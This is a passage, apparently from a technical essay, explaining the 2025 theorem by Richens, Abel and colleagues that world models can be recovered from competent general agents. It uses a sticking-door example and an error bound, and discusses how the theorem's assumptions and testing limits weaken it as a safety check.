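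The number of trials needed depends on the claim being tested. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 real failures without a single false positive. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, collecting that many failures takes about 3,000 trials, so the evidence is often weakest for the most successful policies.

### What success at many goals implies

All these tests need a world model that someone can run and query. Many agents have only a policy, so nobody can inspect their predictions. In *General Agents Need World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover an approximate world model from its choices alone.

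Each goal in the theorem is a sequence of smaller goals, such as reaching the door and then the desk, or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* n is the maximum number of smaller goals in a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could achieve. If δ = 0.1 and the best policy has an 80% chance of achieving a goal, the agent must have at least a 72% chance.

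Suppose that pushing a sticking door opens it 70% of the time, and an observer wants to recover this probability from an agent's choices. The observer has the agent push the door 100 times, closing it again whenever it opens, and lets it choose between two goals by turning left or right before it starts. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times; if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 40, a competent agent turns right, because the door will almost certainly open more than 40 times. When r is 90, it turns left. It switches when r is close to 70, so the observer can estimate the probability from the switching point.

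If the true probability of a transition is p, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the sticking door, with n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is about 4.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take goals of depth nearly 4,700. The error shrinks as goals get deeper because success depends more on knowing the probabilities accurately.

Richens and colleagues show that the result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only one-step goals. To open the door on the next move, an agent only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling. It can always make the right choice without knowing whether pushing works 70% or 95% of the time, so its choices don't reveal which figure is correct.

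The theorem gives some protection against false positives. If the door is locked and never opens, an agent that bets on it opening at least once will fail at a goal it could have achieved by betting the other way. The required success rate rules out such an agent. Rare dangers are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, the bound with the same n and δ is about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the probability, so the recovered model could omit the transition and still satisfy the theorem.

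The assumptions exclude many of the environments where a safety check would matter most. The environment must have a finite number of states, the agent must observe them fully, and the transition probabilities must not change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. A building with a pit fails this condition, and so does the sword-and-shield game, because the agent can never put an item down.

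Trials can't confirm the requirement on the agent either, because it applies to every goal up to the chosen depth. Stacking blocks, folding towels and filling bowls are a tiny fraction of those goals, which also include ones few people would think to test, such as opening a door no more than 70 times out of 100. The theorem therefore gives little reason to infer an accurate world model from a robot's high score on a few familiar tasks.

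Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, an observer's ability to recover a model from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, for instance, contained information about the board that seemed to have little influence on their moves. An observer could recover the same probabilities from a policy that had learned good responses to every goal without planning.
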